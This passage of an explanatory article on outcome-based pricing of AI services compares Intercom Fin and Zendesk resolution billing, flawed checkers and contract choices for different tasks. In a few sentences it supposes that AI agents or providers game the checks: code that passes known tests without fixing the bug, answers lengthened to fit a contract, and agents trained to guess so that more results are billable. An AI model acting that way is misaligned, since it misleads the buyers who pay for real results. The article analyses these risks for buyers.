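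Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a 2026 version that reduces spending on checks. The buyer first checks the answer's length, which costs nothing, and pays for an AI judge only when the answer is short. In a simulation with three older OpenAI models, this left the buyer 14% better off than the best simpler contract, which paid by length alone. Both versions assume that each model's usual answer length is fixed. But Chen and colleagues showed that a provider can lengthen answers with one hidden instruction, so a provider could change the length to suit the contract.

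All these results come from calculations on benchmark data. They assume that both sides know in advance how often each model passes, and that the provider's only choice is which model to run. A real provider could also exploit the checker, for instance by writing code that passes the known tests without fixing the bug, so a buyer who uses such a contract should keep some tests secret.

### Who sells results

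Payment by result is still rare on public price lists. Among the 29 offerings Gupta reviewed, the only example was Sierra, which sells customer-service agents and doesn't publish its rates. Three more examples came from a separate group of companies that Gupta picked for their unusual pricing, and all three sell customer service. Gupta's explanation is that both sides can observe and audit a resolved request.

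Private contracts don't show up in such a census. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI has offered this option to some major customers for tasks such as support requests. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few companies come to dominate AI, only buyers with enough market power to set their own terms will get such deals.

Bret Taylor expects a faster change. In July 2026, he forecast that corporate technology teams would focus more on outcome-based pricing within 12 months (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*). Taylor is well placed to know what large customers are asking for, but he also co-founded Sierra and would gain if the forecast came true.

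### What counts as resolved

Two of the best-known products priced by result are Fin, from the customer-service software company Intercom, and the AI agents of its competitor Zendesk. Both sellers have to decide whether a conversation counts as a result when the customer stops replying.

Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* sets out Intercom's rules. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer writes something like "OK thanks" after Fin's last answer, and "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for more help. Each costs the buyer $0.99. Fin's stated waiting time is 24 hours for companies that use it with another firm's software.

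Zendesk waits 72 hours before a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent dealt with the request. If it did, the resolution is labeled "verified"; otherwise it is only "contained". Zendesk advertises that buyers never pay for abandoned chats. A listing on Amazon's AWS Marketplace gives a price of $1.50 per automated resolution.

| | Fin | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $0.99 | $1.50 |
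| Who judges | A rule about the customer's last message | Rules and a language model |
| Customer leaves dissatisfied without a word | Buyer pays | Depends on the language model's verdict |
| Customer comes back | Refund, if in the same conversation | No second charge within 72 hours |

Zendesk's check is stricter in principle, but Zendesk also supplies the model that grades its work. Fin's rule is cruder but easier for a buyer to verify.

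Minimum charges can also raise the price of a result. Fin's plan for use with other companies' software costs $49 a month and includes 50 resolutions, and unused ones expire. A company that uses only five in a month pays $9.80 for each. Fin's example gives a bill of $99.50 for 100 resolutions, but $49 plus 50 more at $0.99 each is $98.50, so it's worth recalculating the bill here too.

### Paying for customers who give up

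Sher confirms that the buyer pays when a frustrated customer gets an answer from Fin and leaves, unless Fin notices the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. If Fin solves 50 problems in 100 conversations, and 25 of the other customers ask for more help while 25 give up, the buyer pays for 75 resolutions, or $1.49 for each problem solved.

This is the faulty checker from the contract above, which passes half of all failures. It weakens the seller's incentive to improve. If Fin solved ten more of the problems it now gets wrong, Intercom would be paid for only about five more resolutions, because it already charges for about half of those failures.

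The rules also reward a confident answer over a question. If the customer doesn't reply, the buyer pays $0.99 when Fin has guessed at an answer but nothing when it has asked for clarification. A seller that trained its agent to maximise billable results could end up with one that guesses when it should ask. Nothing in Intercom's documents suggests that it has done this, but a buyer can check by reading a sample of the conversations in which the customer stopped replying.

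One exception particularly favors the seller. Buyers can set Fin to collect information before it transfers a customer to a person. If the customer asks for a person but leaves without supplying the information, then according to Sher's page, the conversation counts as resolved and the buyer pays.

### Arguments over who solved it

Often an AI agent and a human both work on a request, and the vendor and the customer disagree about who deserves the credit. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), a customer's post on Intercom's forum, describes 40 tickets that involved Fin. Intercom marked 16 as resolved by Fin, but the customer read them and judged that 9 were not. If Intercom charged $0.99 for each of the 16, the seven that the customer counted as resolved cost about $2.26 each.

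Intercom had told buyers at an event that month that they wouldn't pay if a member of staff replied after Fin. It then corrected itself in the forum, saying that the charge depends on whether the customer asks for more help and that a reply from staff doesn't cancel it. A buyer could have abused the original rule by having staff add a line to every conversation and paying for none of them.

A customer commenting on a Zendesk announcement describes a similar problem. If a ticket arrives before the weekend and staff get to it on Monday, the 72 hours have run out and the system has already counted it as resolved, although a person still has to do the work. In the customer's test of about 100 tickets, roughly 30% of the automated resolutions were not real. Both complaints come from single, dissatisfied customers with small samples, so they show how the definitions fail but not how often.

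Sellers have made these disputes easier to settle. Intercom lets buyers look up every conversation they paid for, and Zendesk (2026) added a table in May that lists the tickets behind each charge.

A seller can also broaden the definition of success. Intercom first charged only for resolutions. It now charges for "outcomes", which include some conversations that Fin hands to a person because the buyer set it up to do so. Intercom argues that such a handoff can be the right result for the business, and it often is, as when Fin collects the details of an insurance claim before a person decides it. But the buyer then pays Intercom $0.99 and also pays the person who takes over.

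Sales conversations raise the same problem as upcoding in hospitals. Fin charges $9.99 for a potential customer who meets the buyer's criteria and $0.99 for one who doesn't, and Fin itself decides which price applies. The buyer writes the criteria, so they could pay more if the criteria are vague. If a potential customer meets the criteria, Fin charges $9.99 even for sending them to a page where they can sign up themselves.

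### Easy cases and results nobody can check

Intercom reports that Fin resolves 67% of conversations on average. The requests an AI agent resolves are likely to be the easy ones, so the work of a buyer's staff would probably fall by less than two thirds.

Suppose a company receives 600 easy requests a month that take its staff 4 minutes each and 400 hard ones that take 20 minutes each. If the agent resolves all the easy requests and none of the hard ones, its resolution rate is 60%, but it saves only 23% of staff time. If every resolution has the same price, the seller has little reason to work on the hard requests, which take more computing and fail more often. The buyer could pay more for resolving hard requests, or use a help page that costs nothing per visit to handle the easiest ones.

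Outside customer service, good measures of success are harder to find. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite Amazon guidance that suggests paying a recruitment agent one amount for each candidate successfully screened and another for each hire. Screening is easy to count, but paying for it rewards volume, much as token pricing does. A hire is closer to what the company wants, but it also depends on the salary, the manager and the candidate. The company may also not know for a year whether the hire was good.

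A strategy memo may never produce a result that the buyer can check. The buyer could pay according to a reader's score, but the reader would be an unreliable checker, and the payment needed to encourage careful work would be high. An AI judge might also prefer a longer memo. In such cases the buyer is better off paying for tokens or access, limiting the spending and judging the work directly.

### Matching the payment to the task

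The choice depends mostly on who can predict the size of the job and whether anyone can easily check the result. Token pricing works well when the buyer can do both, because the buyer can find the right effort setting and keep the savings. When the seller can predict the size better and errors are easy to spot, a fixed price protects the buyer from paying extra for long runs. Payment by outcome requires a checker that rarely passes bad work.

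A buyer can also combine schemes, for example by paying for tokens up to a limit and adding a bonus for work that passes a test. Whichever scheme the buyer chooses, they need to watch for the fault it encourages.

| Kind of task | Payment that suits it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many short questions with known answers | By the token | Cost per completed task at several effort settings |
| Everyday chat and drafting by staff | Subscription with a quota | The same set of test questions every month, and any change to defaults or limits |
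| Similar jobs of predictable size, such as reading invoices | Fixed price per task | A random sample for errors, with free correction |
| Coding jobs of unpredictable size | By the token, with a limit for each job | Spending on failed runs |
| Coding jobs with reliable tests | By outcome, or by the token with a bonus for passing | Some tests that the seller hasn't seen |
| Customer requests with a clear ending | By outcome | Conversations that ended in silence, and staff time saved |
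| Summaries where a mistake could do serious harm | By the token on a named model, with a bonus or penalty after expert review | A sample that an expert compares with the originals |
| Strategy memos and open-ended research | By the token or subscription, with a spending limit | The buyer's own reading of a shorter and a longer version |
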